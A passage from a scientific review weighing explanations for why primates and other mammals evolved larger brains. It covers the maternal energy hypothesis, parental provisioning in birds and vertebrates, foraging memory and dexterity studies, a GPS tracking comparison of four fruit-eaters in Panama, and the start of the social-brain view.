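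The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. If hourly intake is only 20% higher than the formula gives, the human feeding time falls from 9.3 to 7.8 hours, which is within the limit. Meat, marrow, or roots pounded with a stone might provide that much without cooking. The conclusion also depends on assuming a fixed energy use per neuron, which rules out brains that need less. The explanation of the gorilla's brain size assumes that a gorilla would benefit from more neurons if it could supply the energy for them.

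## The view that a mother's energy supply limits her offspring's brains

The gut trade-off and the feeding-time calculation both concern an adult that has to fuel its own brain. But a mammal's brain grows mostly before weaning, when the mother supplies the energy, first through the placenta and then in milk. The biological anthropologist Robert Martin therefore proposed in 1981 that an adult's brain size depends less on its own metabolism than on its mother's. Under his maternal energy hypothesis, her energy use limits how fast the young brain can grow, and the length of pregnancy and suckling limits how long she can fuel that growth.

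### Martin's evidence

Martin started from the observation that brain size and basal metabolic rate scale with body mass in nearly the same way. *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution* (Martin and Isler, 2010) reports that brain size scales with body mass to the power 0.76 across 309 species of placental mammals (all living mammals except marsupials and egg-layers). Basal metabolic rate scales with body mass to the power of about 0.75. A mammal 16 times heavier than another therefore has roughly 8 times the brain size and 8 times the metabolic rate, as one would expect if metabolism limited brain size.

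They argue that the adult's own metabolism can't be what limits brain size. Relative to body size, brain size varies about 25-fold among mammals, while basal metabolic rate varies only about fourfold. Primates have larger brains than other mammals but no higher metabolic rates. Marsupials use 30–35% less energy at rest than placentals of the same weight, yet their brains are about as large on average. These facts would be equally strong evidence against a limit set by the mother's metabolic rate, since she belongs to the same species. The maternal hypothesis is consistent with them only because it also includes time, so a mother with a slow metabolism can still produce a large-brained offspring if she carries or suckles it for longer.

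The numerical match has not held up well. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* reports that a brain's energy use rises with its mass to the power 0.86, so a brain 8 times heavier needs only about 6 times the energy. Correcting for shared ancestry also lowers the exponent for brain size, to 0.59 in one estimate that Martin and Isler cite. If the relationship between brain and body size is curved, as Venditti and colleagues found, no single exponent describes it. Martin himself later put less weight on scaling.

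The evidence from pregnancy is stronger. *Relation of Gestation Time to Brain Weight for Placental Mammals*, a 1974 analysis of 91 species, showed that gestation length correlates more closely with a newborn's brain size than with its body size. Martin and Isler repeated the comparison with 92 species and found that gestation length accounted for 84% of the variation in newborn brain mass and 72% in newborn body mass. After they removed the influence of the other measurements, the partial correlation with gestation length was 0.71 for brain mass and only 0.12 for body mass.

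Newborn primates also have brains about twice as heavy as those of other newborn mammals of the same weight. Relative to their mothers, newborn primates weigh at least as much as other newborns, so the difference comes from a larger brain rather than a smaller body. At least part of primates' larger brain size therefore arises while the mother is the offspring's only source of energy.

### How the mother's diet enters

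The hypothesis links diet to brain size through the mother's metabolic rate. Leaf-eating mammals appear to have lower basal metabolic rates than fruit-eaters. Martin and Isler infer that a leaf-eating mother supplies energy to her fetus more slowly, and that this limits the growth of its brain. Unlike the gut trade-off, which occurs within a single adult, this mechanism involves the effect of a mother's diet on her offspring's brain.

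Both the gut trade-off and maternal energy could explain why monkeys and apes with larger guts have smaller brains, because leaf-eaters have both large guts and slow metabolisms. Fruit-eating bats, however, have both larger brains and larger guts than insect-eating bats, contrary to the gut trade-off. Insect-eating bats typically have lower metabolic rates, so Martin and Isler suggest that maternal energy could explain the difference. But they also describe a study of 313 bat species by Kate Jones and Ann MacLarnon, which found that brain size was linked to gestation but had almost no link to metabolic rate. Martin and Isler reply that some bats hibernate and have unusual reproductive cycles, which may have hidden the link to metabolic rate. The bat findings are evidence against the gut trade-off and for the importance of pregnancy, but they don't support the idea that diet affects brain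 size through the mother's metabolic rate.

### The challenge from shared ancestry

Mark Pagel and Paul Harvey challenged that metabolic step in 1988. They compared averages for taxonomic families of mammals to reduce the effect of shared ancestry. Gestation length was still associated with newborn brain size, but basal metabolic rate was no longer associated with adult brain size. They also found that a mother's metabolic rate did not predict her newborn's brain size, according to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*.

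Martin responded by analysing 51 species with independent contrasts, a method that replaces species' values with the differences between related branches of the family tree. He found the reverse of Pagel and Harvey's result. Relative brain size correlated with metabolic rate (r = 0.47), and its correlation with gestation was no longer significant. Isler and van Schaik (2006) supported his finding on metabolism with a much larger sample in *Metabolic costs of brain size evolution*. Across 347 mammal species, brain size and basal metabolic rate were still correlated after they controlled for body size and ancestry.

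Poor data had caused some of the confusion. Close relatives have brains of similar size, so measurement errors are large relative to the differences between them. A 1989 study of 174 species had reported no significant link between brain size and metabolic rate. Rodents made up about 45% of its sample, and a mistake in the data had added 0.59 g to every rodent brain, which is more than a whole mouse brain weighs. The link became significant once Isler and van Schaik corrected the figures. Aiello and Wheeler had cited the faulty study to support their premise that large-brained mammals have ordinary metabolic rates.

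In a sample of 320 placental species, Martin and Isler report modest partial correlations with brain size, 0.21 for metabolic rate and 0.31 for gestation length. Metabolic rate and gestation length were negatively correlated with each other, which suggests that mammals grow large brains either quickly or over a long pregnancy, but seldom both.

A correlation between adult brain size and metabolic rate does not show that the mother's energy supply matters. Researchers have one metabolic rate per species, and it describes the mother and her grown offspring equally well. Brain size could also influence metabolic rate, because brain tissue contributes to it. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* cites an estimate that brain mass explains up to 20% of the differences in metabolic rate between rodent species of the same body mass. A better test is whether the mother's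 investment at each stage matches the brain growth at that stage.

### Brain growth before and after birth

Barton and Capellini (2011), in *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, ran this test on data from 128 placental species, correcting for body size and ancestry. Species with longer pregnancies had larger-brained newborns, and species that suckled their young for longer had more brain growth after birth. The length of lactation made no difference to brain size at birth, nor did the length of pregnancy affect brain growth afterwards. If large-brained mammals simply did everything slowly, the length of each period should have predicted brain growth both before and after birth.

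Among the roughly 45 species with suitable data, those with a higher basal metabolic rate had larger-brained newborns for a given length of pregnancy, a link that Pagel and Harvey had failed to find. Any effect of metabolic rate on brain growth after birth depended on including humans, whose brains grow far more in that period than those of other mammals of similar size and length of lactation. Milk composition showed no effect either, though the sample was small.

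Barton and Capellini also found that large-brained species live longer and start breeding later, but both associations disappeared once they accounted for the length of gestation and lactation. They conclude that larger brains take longer to grow and so prolong the mother's investment. On this reading, selection for larger brains lengthened pregnancy and suckling, rather than short pregnancies keeping brains small. The mother's time is then part of k, the fitness given up per gram of brain in the D, k and M model, because she can suckle for another month by delaying her next birth.

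Marsupials are a useful comparison because they grow so little in the womb. Pregnancy lasts from 12 days to about a month, the placenta works for only the last few days, and lactation can last 20 times as long as pregnancy. Weisbecker and Goswami (2010), in *Brain size, life history, and metabolism at the marsupial/placental dichotomy*, compared 45 marsupials with 69 placentals. They calculated how much of the variation in relative brain size each trait could explain by itself after correcting for ancestry.

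| Trait | Marsupials | Placentals |
|---|---|---|
| Basal metabolic rate | 3% (not significant) | 11% |
| Length of gestation | 0% (not significant) | 7% |
| Age at weaning | 21% | 12% |
| Litter size | 24% | 21% |

Weisbecker and Goswami attribute the difference to the placenta. A placental mother is in direct physiological contact with her fetus for weeks or months, so a faster metabolism can deliver more energy to the fetus's brain each day. A marsupial mother has to rely on long lactation and a small litter. Bandicoots, which suckle only briefly, have small brains for marsupials. Echidnas lay eggs and have very low metabolic rates, yet their brains are as large as those of some of the larger-brained placentals. A mammal therefore doesn't need a fast metabolism to run a large brain.

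The absence of a link between metabolic rate and brain size in marsupials is not conclusive, because their metabolic rates differ little after correcting for body size, and a sample of 45 species could miss a weak effect. But it suggests a test of how diet affects brain size. If eating leaves limits brain size by slowing the mother's metabolism during pregnancy, the difference in relative brain size between leaf-eaters and fruit-eaters should be smaller among marsupials than among placentals.

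The two studies disagree about litter size. Weisbecker and Goswami found that species with small litters had larger brains, even in an analysis that also included gestation and weaning age. Barton and Capellini found no effect of litter size on brain growth, before or after birth, once they accounted for gestation or lactation. Weisbecker and Goswami studied adult brains rather than growth in each period, which may explain some of the disagreement.

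### The expensive brain framework

Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik placed maternal energy within a wider scheme, the expensive brain hypothesis, in *The Expensive Brain* (2009). Heldstab and colleagues defend this hypothesis. Under it, the energy for a larger brain can come from a higher total intake, from savings on digestion, movement, growth or reproduction, or from a mixture of these, so the gut trade-off is one option among several. If a brain needs an extra 10 kcal a day, for example, a richer diet might supply 6 and slower growth might save the other 4.

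In their large sample of mammals, species with larger brains had larger newborns and fewer offspring per year. Among species that usually bear a single, well-developed infant, those with large brains took longer to mature. Among species that bear litters of helpless young, those with large brains had smaller litters instead. The exceptions were some carnivores in which other group members help to feed the young. Mothers in these species had relatively large brains and still produced more offspring in less time. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* describes a similar pattern across mammals, in which species whose fathers or other helpers carry or feed the young have larger brains.

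The framework allows so many ways of saving energy that failing to find any particular one cannot refute it. A stronger test would specify in advance where a given lineage should save energy. The pattern in litter-bearing and single-birth mammals is a step toward such a test, because the two groups reduce reproduction in different ways.

### Parents that go on feeding their young

*Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* also extends Martin's idea to fathers, helpers and animals that don't produce milk. In the paper's account, the growing brain of every large-brained animal uses a great deal of energy, as it does in human children, before it is good at finding food. A young animal left to feed itself would have to find that energy without much help from its brain, so parents supply it until the brain is working.

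Birds show the effect clearly because species differ so much in how they raise their chicks. Precocial species, such as chickens, ducks and ostriches, have chicks that hatch well developed and soon find their own food. Altricial species, such as crows, parrots and sparrows, have helpless chicks that their parents feed for weeks or months. Precocial chicks hatch with more developed brains, but altricial species have larger brains as adults. Feeding after hatching can explain this reversal, unlike the energy available before birth or hatching, which Martin emphasized early on.

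*Clever birds need caring parents* (Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, 2023) reports a comparison of 1,176 bird species led by Michael Griesser. Griesser and colleagues estimated the parents' investment from clutch size, egg mass and the time spent feeding the young, and found it was the critical factor in brain size. The number of birds caring for a brood made no difference. Group size, the duration of social bonds and ecological niche explained almost nothing more about brain size once the analysis allowed for provisioning. The main exceptions were behaviours that directly affect a bird's energy balance, such as long-distance migration.

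Van Schaik and colleagues, whose review summarises this result, are cautious about taking it as evidence for energy over cognitive demand. Feeding chicks well requires skill at finding food and avoiding predators, so provisioning may reflect the same cognitive abilities as the ecological measures but be easier to measure precisely. A cleverer parent can also bring home more food, so cognition can itself raise the energy supply. Another large study did find an effect of foraging. In *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, Hardie and Cooney (2022) compared 1,886 species and found that foraging niche and the altricial–precocial difference both strongly predicted brain size. The results may differ because the teams measured parental care differently.

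In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (2025), the broadest test so far, Song, Griesser and van Schaik compared 2,580 vertebrate species. Among mammals, birds and cartilaginous fishes (sharks, rays and their relatives), species with larger newborns tended to have larger adult brains. Ray-finned fishes, amphibians and reptiles showed no such relationship overall. In all four cold-blooded groups that the researchers could test, the relationship was absent among species that abandon their eggs.

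Song and colleagues also tested Martin's metabolic link, using path analysis, which compares possible chains of cause and effect. In 240 mammals and 177 birds, newborn size and body temperature had direct effects on brain size, but basal metabolic rate did not. Warmer animals have faster metabolisms, so temperature could have produced some of the correlation that earlier studies found between metabolism and brain size. The analysis does not quite overturn Barton and Capellini's result, because it used newborn body size and adult brain size, while theirs concerned the brain at birth. Still, it makes the metabolic link the least secure part of the maternal view.

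That matters for diet because Martin's explanation for why leaf-eaters have small brains depends on metabolic rate. A richer diet might still affect brain size in another way, by letting a mother bear a larger infant or suckle it for longer. None of these studies measured whether fruit-eating mothers do so.

### More brain or more offspring

A mother with spare energy could use it to have more offspring instead of offspring with larger brains. Suppose she has 120 units of energy for a litter, and that ordinary young need 20 units each while larger-brained young need 30. She can raise six ordinary young or four with larger brains. If 30% of ordinary young survive to breed, the six leave 1.8 survivors on average, so larger brains are an advantage only if they raise survival above 45%.

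If her energy supply doubles to 240 units, she can raise twelve ordinary young or eight with larger brains. Larger brains are still the better choice only if more than 45% of the larger-brained young survive. The richer diet doubles the number she can raise either way but does not change which choice is better. Spare energy favours larger brains only if something else limits the number of young, for example if a mother can carry only one infant at a time. Even then, she might use the energy to wean that infant sooner and breed again.

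The maternal view identifies when energy is most likely to limit the brain and who has to supply it, but it doesn't by itself explain why the energy is spent on brains. The carnivores with helpers had more young as well as relatively large brains. And the mice bred for a high metabolic rate did not have significantly larger brains, even after many generations of mothers with fast metabolisms.

In *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, Isler and van Schaik suggest, in line with the expensive brain hypothesis, that almost every species would benefit from a larger brain but species differ in their ability to supply the energy it needs. Song and colleagues find some support for this when they compare birds and mammals with fishes. Birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives still have much larger brains for their size than fishes with more complex ones, so cognitive demand alone can't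 explain the gap. But these groups differ greatly in body temperature and parental care. Fruit-eating and leaf-eating monkeys are all warm-blooded and suckle their young, and the difference in their brain size is far smaller, so differences in cognitive demand could more easily explain it.

One possible benefit is that more of the young survive. *Slowly but Surely*, a 2025 analysis of primates, found that larger-brained species lose fewer of their young, even though the young take longer to grow up. Relative brain size predicted the survival of the young but a species' maximum adult lifespan did not, which suggests that infants don't survive better merely because their mothers live longer. This test is rough, because many of the lifespans come from captive animals and brain size is closely tied to the pace of life. It also doesn't show how larger brains help the young, who may be better at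 finding food or escaping predators, or may have parents who are better at both.

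## The view that finding food demands larger brains

Supporters of energetic explanations assume that a larger brain would be useful and don't have to specify how. Supporters of the cognitive demand view start with how it would be useful, arguing that an animal living on fruit, nuts or hidden insects gains more from a good memory or skilful hands than a leaf-eater does. In the D, k and M model, such foods raise D whether or not they supply more energy than leaves.

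### Remembering where fruit grows and when it ripens

In an early comparison across primates, *Primates, brains and ecology* (Clutton-Brock and Harvey, 1980) found that, within families, leaf-eaters had smaller relative brain sizes than fruit-eaters, and relative brain size also varied with home range size. Differences between families correlated with home range size and body size. *Comparative tests of primate cognition* (Deaner, 2000) explains that researchers took fruit-eating and range size as signs of how much "spatiotemporal mapping" an animal has to do, meaning how much it must track where and when food is available. Neither variable measures memory directly. Range size is also ambiguous, because an animal whose brain uses a lot of energy may need a larger range to find enough food.

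In *Distribution Patterns of Tropical Plant Foods as an Evolutionary Stimulus*, the anthropologist Katharine Milton (1981) argued that memory connects diet to brain size. She started from the observation that plant foods in tropical forests are scattered but predictable. A fruit tree stays in one place and bears fruit on a rough schedule, so a primate that remembers where the tree is and when its fruit ripens can go straight to it, saving the time and energy of a random search. Memory would be much less useful if food appeared at random, with no pattern to learn, or if it grew everywhere and was easy to find.

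Milton's main example was the howler and spider monkeys of Barro Colorado Island in Panama, which are about the same size. By her figures, reported in *Gut Thinking* (Radetsky 1995), a spider monkey's brain weighs 107 g and a howler's 50.4 g. A howler troop lived on about 30 hectares, while the spider monkeys ranged over at least 300 and perhaps 800. The higher estimate fits Milton's 1981 paper, which describes the spider monkeys' supplying area as "over 25 times as large" as the howlers' (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *What really made primate brains so big?*). Spider monkeys have to keep track of at least 100 kinds of fruit and thousands of trees in that area. They also search alone or in small parties, whereas a howler that forgets a tree can follow the rest of its troop.

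Finding leaves takes less memory than finding fruit because leaves are more plentiful and more evenly spread. In Scientific American's *Diet and Primate Evolution*, Milton describes two ways for a primate to live on plants. It can evolve a gut that can process low-quality food found almost anywhere, or it can search for the best food and remember where it was. Howler monkeys tend towards the first. Food takes about 20 hours to pass through a howler but only four to pass through a spider monkey. Bacteria in the howler's large colon ferment fibre into as much as 31% of the energy it needs each day. A howler uses one or perhaps two large fruiting trees a day, while a spider monkey often visits five, ten or more.

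The contrast is a matter of degree, however. Howlers spend about half their feeding time on fruit for most of the year, and they are choosy about leaves. Radetsky describes troops heading straight for kapok trees, whose new leaves appeal to them for only a few hours. The two monkeys also differ socially, because spider monkey parties keep splitting up and rejoining. Milton suggests that a larger brain also helped spider monkeys recognise group members and understand their calls. A single pair of species can't separate these influences. The pair is also extreme, because the spider monkey's brain is 112% heavier than the howler's, while the average difference between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters in the 2017 study was 25%. Milton did find the same general pattern in published brain sizes for other primates, but she did so before biologists had good methods for handling shared ancestry.

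### Getting at hidden food

Sue Parker and Kathleen Gibson proposed a different problem in 1977, based on capuchin monkeys and great apes. Some of the richest foods in a forest lie inside something else, such as a nut in its shell or a grub in a branch. An animal has to infer that the food is there and carry out several steps in the right order, sometimes with a tool. This extractive foraging therefore requires skilled, planned manipulation, which an animal could have without an especially good memory for places.

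Most leaves need only picking and chewing, because their main defences are fibre and toxic chemicals, which the gut must handle rather than the hands. Mountain gorillas are one exception. They live largely on leaves, stems and other vegetation, but use 72 distinct hand actions, according to an earlier study cited by Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016) in *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*.

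### Evidence that would favour demand over energy

Milton's own account includes energy. As Radetsky reports it, a small change in foraging behaviour improved the monkeys' diet, the surplus energy went into a slightly larger brain, and the larger brain improved their foraging again. The energetic explanation lacks the first step, in which greater skill at getting food makes a larger brain advantageous.

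Evidence that large-brained animals are clever would fit both explanations, because the energetic one also assumes that larger brains are useful. Only the demand view predicts that fruit-eaters should outperform leaf-eaters at tasks involved in finding fruit, such as remembering many locations, without doing better at everything else. It also predicts that the brain regions those tasks rely on should be enlarged in the species with this advantage, and that the advantage should bring them more food in the wild.

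Suppose a fruit-eating monkey and a leaf-eating relative are tested on remembering places and on telling quantities apart. If the fruit-eater does better only at remembering places, foraging probably selected for that ability. If it does better on both tests by a similar margin, it may have a larger general-purpose brain, which a richer diet could have permitted without food becoming harder to find.

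### What memory is worth to a forager

Charles Janson measured part of the benefit in wild capuchins in Argentina. He set up eight feeding sites, typically 200 m or more apart, and stocked them with pieces of banana. The reward grew with the time since the monkeys' last visit, by one piece every hour at half the sites and every two hours at the others, up to 48 hours. The researchers put the bananas out only when the group came within 50 m, so the monkeys could not choose a site by sight or smell.

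If the monkeys emptied a nearby fast-growing site 4 hours ago and a distant slow-growing site 40 hours ago, the near site now holds 4 pieces of food and the far one 20. A monkey that knows only the distances will go to the near site, and also knowing which site grows faster will make this mistake more tempting. To choose the far site, it has to keep track of the time since each visit.

The monkeys' movements best fitted a model in which they used distance, growth rate and elapsed time together. Janson (2019), in *Foraging Benefits of Ecological Cognition in Fruit-Eating Primates*, then calculated that choosing sites by distance alone brought in at least twice as much food per unit of time as choosing without any of this information. Using all three brought in 13% more than distance alone. In computer simulations covering a wider range of conditions, the gain from tracking time was usually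 30–35%.

Most of the benefit, then, comes from the simplest kind of memory. Janson adds that a forager that always goes to the nearest patch it hasn't recently used does almost as well as one that takes the best possible route, and that there is little evidence that primates plan several stops ahead. Tracking time is a better candidate for a task that rewards a larger brain. But the simulations left out competitors, and in Janson's preliminary trials, frequent visits by other animals could eliminate the advantage of tracking time.

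The simulations also suggest why timing might matter less to some leaf-eaters. When Janson increased the time food took to pass through the gut from 2 hours to 24, which is typical of many leaf-eaters, a forager that tracked time did about 4% worse than one that used distance alone, because it kept arriving too full to eat what had accumulated. When the gut's capacity was also doubled, the forager that tracked time did 35% better. Howlers have a slow gut and a large colon, so it isn't obvious which result applies to them. The experiment involved only one species, so it can't show whether animals that are better at timing have larger brains.

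### Skilful hands and large brains

Researchers have compared more species for extractive foraging. Heldstab and colleagues watched 36 primate species eating in zoos and recorded 962 bouts of food handling. They sorted the actions into eight categories, based on whether the animal used one hand or two, whether its hands and fingers moved together or independently, and whether both hands worked on the same object. The categories could be ranked by difficulty, because a species that could perform a difficult action could usually perform the easier ones too. Each species' score was the highest level it reached in a bout, averaged across its bouts.

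Species with larger brains for their body mass scored higher. In the best-fitting model, doubling brain size at a given body mass raised the score by about 0.9 of a level, roughly the difference in score between a species that lives in trees and one that lives mostly on the ground. Primates with higher scores also did better on cognitive tests in other studies. Tool-using species scored about 0.9 of a level higher than other species. Extractive foragers scored half a level higher than other species, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and extractive foraging explained only about 8% of the variation in scores.

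Diet quality showed no relationship with the complexity of manipulation. Heldstab and colleagues rated each diet by the energy value of its foods, from 8 for insects and 5 for fruit down to 1 for mature leaves. Simply comparing insect- and fruit-eaters with leaf- and gum-eaters gave much the same result. Species with more skilful hands do tend to have larger brains, but fruit-eaters in this sample did not handle food in more complex ways than leaf-eaters. This makes it hard to explain the link between diet and brain size by extraction.

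Zoo food may have hidden a difference, since some animals ate chopped fruit or pellets that needed little handling. However, species in one zoo that ate the same kind of chopped fruit still varied in their highest level of handling from 1 to 6. It is also uncertain whether a demand for dexterity enlarged the brain or an already large brain allowed more complex handling, and Heldstab and colleagues favour a feedback between the two. They note that an earlier study of carnivores found no correlation between brain size and forelimb dexterity, and suggest that the anatomy of a paw may limit the dexterity a larger brain allows.

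### Self-control and breadth of diet

*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a 2014 study in which Evan MacLean and colleagues compared cognition itself across an unusually wide range of animals, giving two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place and then watched someone move it to another. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the second, the animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get food and was then given a transparent one. Reaching straight for the visible food, and so hitting the cylinder, counted as an error.

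Both tasks test whether an animal can hold back a habitual or impulsive response. A forager might need this ability to abandon a patch that has stopped producing. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of performance, and social group size predicted little. Species that eat a wider variety of foods also did better, mainly among primates, according to *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*. Consistent with this, Chambers and colleagues found that the number of food types a primate eats predicts its brain size. But a varied diet is not necessarily a diet of fruit, since Milton's howlers, the leaf-eaters in her comparison, ate from as many as 25 plant species in a day.

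Diet correlates with brain size relative to the body, but *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* points out that self-control in MacLean's data correlated with absolute brain size and not strongly with relative size. A heavy enough leaf-eater has as large a brain as a lighter fruit-eater, so absolute size would predict equal self-control in the two despite their different diets. Linking fruit to cognition through relative brain size requires evidence that the brain tissue a fruit-eater has beyond what its body size predicts improves its thinking, and these data do not provide it.

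The correlation with brain size may not hold outside monkeys and apes, either. *Self-control has a social role in primates* points out that in MacLean's results, brain size predicted performance among anthropoids, but the relationship was not significant among other mammals (p = 0.71). In the first task, only the anthropoids did better than chance as a group. Some of the other groups were very small, with six species of lemurs and their relatives and three of birds, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest ability.

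Self-control is also a poor test of the foraging view because it is useful for many purposes. *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* explains that both the ecological and the social hypothesis predict it, because an animal may have to change its behaviour when its food supply or companions change. MacLean's finding that group size mattered little is some evidence against the social hypothesis, but it does not link self-control to eating fruit. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a study of pheasants in which birds that did worse on self-control tasks had more varied diets.

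### Which parts of the brain

If remembering fruit trees selected for larger brains, the regions that handle spatial memory should have grown more than the rest. Whole-brain size is too coarse a measure to show this. Mars, Neubert and colleagues argue in *Primate comparative neuroscience using magnetic resonance imaging* (2014) that changes in single areas and their connections are more likely to correspond to particular behaviours, while overall size reflects many such changes at once.

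Studies of single brain regions have often disagreed. In *Primate mosaic brain evolution reflects selection on sensory and cognitive specialization* (2019), DeCasien and Higham describe some studies that linked a larger neocortex to larger groups, another that found the largest neocortex in species living in pairs, and others that suggested a larger neocortex in fruit-eaters or in species active by day. Most of these studies examined one social factor at a time, which is risky when factors overlap. If fruit-eaters in a sample also tend to live in large groups, a study that tests only group size will attribute any effect of diet to group size. DeCasien and Higham's own analysis related diet, social life and activity period to the relative sizes of 33 regions.

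Earlier research was more consistent about the senses. Primates with enlarged visual regions tend to have reduced regions for smell, and vice versa. In Milton's account, vision matters alongside memory because sharper sight and colour vision help primates pick out ripe fruit. A fruit-eater might then have a larger brain partly because it processes more visual detail. Fruit would still have selected for the extra tissue, but because it helped primates see rather than remember or plan.

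*Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) raises the possibility that the correlation between brain size and cognitive performance may be spurious, because larger brains also handle more sensory input and finer movement. The handling scores of Heldstab and colleagues could likewise reflect motor control rather than cognition. In their small sample of brain regions, though, higher scores were associated with a larger neocortex but not with a larger cerebellum, which has a major role in coordinating movement.

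Even a clear match between diet and the size of one brain region would need careful interpretation. Connected regions tend to grow together, as Mars and colleagues point out, so an enlarged region may have grown because selection favoured another region connected to it. A region's volume is also an imperfect guide to how many neurons or connections it has.

### The routes of four fruit-eaters in Panama

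Dunbar and Shultz argue in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* that smart foraging can explain primates' large brains only if primates forage differently from other mammals. In *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter* (2024), Hirsch, Kays and colleagues tested this on Barro Colorado, the island where Milton had studied her monkeys. They compared two primates, the white-faced capuchin and the spider monkey, with two smaller-brained members of the raccoon family, the kinkajou and the coati.

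Researchers who follow a fruit-eating animal through a forest seldom know which food it has missed. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this problem by working from December to March, when all four species eat mainly the fruit of one large tree, *Dipteryx oleifera*. Its crowns turn pink and purple in flower, so the team could map almost every fruiting tree on the island from drone photographs. Collars recorded each animal's GPS position every four minutes and measured its movement, which allowed the team to separate active time in a tree from rest. The analysis covered 42 animals and 1,990 days of tracking over two seasons.

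For each animal and day, they calculated

path efficiency = time spent active in *Dipteryx* trees / distance travelled

An animal that moves directly from one fruiting tree to the next should score higher than one that wanders. If larger brains help animals find fruit, the monkeys should score higher than the kinkajous and coatis.

| | Capuchin | Spider monkey | Kinkajou | Coati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
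| Brain mass (g) | 70 | 105 | 33 | 44 |
| Brain size relative to a typical mammal of its weight | 4.16 | 2.93 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Home range (ha) | 122 | 770 | 30 | 151 |
| Distance travelled per day (km) | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| *Dipteryx* trees visited per day | 8.3 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| Active time in those trees per day (min) | 83 | 119 | 76 | 138 |
| Share of *Dipteryx* in the fruit eaten | 80% | 85% | 76% | 99% |
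| Active minutes per km | 24 | 39 | 26 | 39 |
| The same, adjusted for other fruit | 30 | 46 | 34 | 40 |

The last two rows come from dividing the averages, so they only approximate the daily ratios that Hirsch and colleagues analysed. Still, the ranking in these rows depends little on brain size. The coati, which has the smallest relative brain, does as well as the spider monkey before the adjustment for other fruit, and the capuchin, which has the largest, comes last both before and after it. In the full statistical analysis, the primates were not significantly more efficient than the other two species, with or without the adjustment.

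All four species were nevertheless good at finding the trees. They visited between 4 and 12 a day on average, while simulated animals moving at random over the same ground found fewer than one. Some knowledge of where to go does seem to help animals find fruit, but a coati's brain is apparently enough for that.

The team also considered whether clever animals might eat quickly and then rest or play for the rest of the day, which would lower their score. In that case the monkeys should have been more efficient at the start of the day, when they were hungriest, but they had no advantage in either the first two hours or the first four.

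Hirsch and colleagues conclude that their result "refutes a key assumption" of the fruit-diet hypothesis. They link it to anatomy, since navigation relies mainly on the hippocampus, while primate brains expanded mostly in the neocortex and cerebellum. Spatial memory meets neither the standard of enlarged regions nor that of better performance on a specific task. *Why did primates evolve such big brains?*, the researchers' article for a general audience in The Conversation, uses the milder phrase "a serious dent", which fits the evidence better.

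### How far the Panama result reaches

Path efficiency measures time spent in fruit trees, so it measures food only indirectly. Suppose two animals each travel 3 km and eat 30 fruits. If one takes two minutes per fruit and the other takes four, the slower eater feeds for 120 minutes instead of 60 and scores twice as high, although both have eaten the same amount. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about how fast the four species eat. They add that monkeys may extract more nutrients from each fruit, and that a kilometre of climbing and leaping probably uses more energy than a kilometre on the ground. A monkey could therefore eat better than its score suggests, though nobody has shown that it does.

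The distance in the formula also includes travel for purposes other than finding fruit. Janson's capuchins usually switched from bananas in the morning to insects in the afternoon. If the capuchins in Panama do something similar, their search for insects lowers their score for finding fruit. The figures for the first hours of the day partly avoid this problem.

Hirsch and colleagues describe the four species as facing the same spatial problem, but a spider monkey's home range is about 25 times as large as a kinkajou's. The spider monkey may therefore have to remember far more to be equally efficient. This argument is weaker for the capuchin, whose range is slightly smaller than the coati's.

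Supporters of Milton's view can also object that the study covered one kind of fruit in one season. The researchers chose a time when nearly all the fruit came from a single species, which made the food easy to map but removed much of the problem Milton described. An animal that only has to visit *Dipteryx* trees doesn't need to know when a hundred other species fruit. Memory may matter most when fruit is scarce, which is when Milton saw spider monkeys seek out every source in the forest, and the *Dipteryx* season begins just after such a period ends.

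Hirsch and colleagues considered whether fruit was so plentiful that the animals had no need to be efficient. They rejected this because all the species did far better than chance and were more efficient when hungry. Their answer is reasonable for routes between known trees, but it doesn't cover timing, and they suggest that larger brains may help animals judge when a tree is worth visiting. They also mention extractive foraging as a possible explanation, because the capuchin has the largest relative brain of the four and is the only one that regularly extracts hidden food and uses tools. That would not account for the spider monkey, whose brain is also large.

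A more basic limitation is that the 42 animals belong to only two lineages, so the study amounts to one comparison between monkeys and the raccoon family, which differ in much besides brain size. A coati, for example, may find fallen fruit by smell, while a monkey has to remember the tree. The study also included no leaf-eaters, so it could not test whether fruit-eating enlarges the brain within a lineage. All four species have larger brains than expected for their own taxonomic groups, though the coati's is only slightly larger. This fits the view that the difficulty of finding fruit selected for larger brains in each lineage from a different starting point, but it fits equally well with the view that fruit supplied the energy for them.

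## The view that diet supplies the energy and social life the demand

On Barro Colorado, coatis reached fruit trees about as efficiently as spider monkeys did, with brains less than half the size. If finding fruit doesn't require a brain as large as a spider monkey's, something else may have favored the monkeys' larger brains. Robin Dunbar and Susanne Shultz think that fruit supplies the energy for a larger brain, but that the advantage of having one comes from managing social relationships in groups.

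On this view, monkeys and apes are safer from predators in larger groups, but crowding leads to conflict, and the stress lowers females' fertility. Primates limit the damage by grooming a few close allies, who protect them from harassment. Keeping track of these alliances, and of those between other animals, takes a good deal of cognition. Dangerous habitats thus select for larger groups, and larger groups select for larger brains, which need more energy.

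### Diet as a selection pressure, a constraint or a by-product

In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz treat diet as a constraint on brain size. Overcoming a constraint is "necessary, but not sufficient" for a large brain to evolve, because the animal also needs a reason to have one. They object to studies, such as one by DeCasien and colleagues, that enter diet and group size in a regression as rival predictors of brain size. They consider this a category error because it treats a constraint and a cause as competing answers to the same question.

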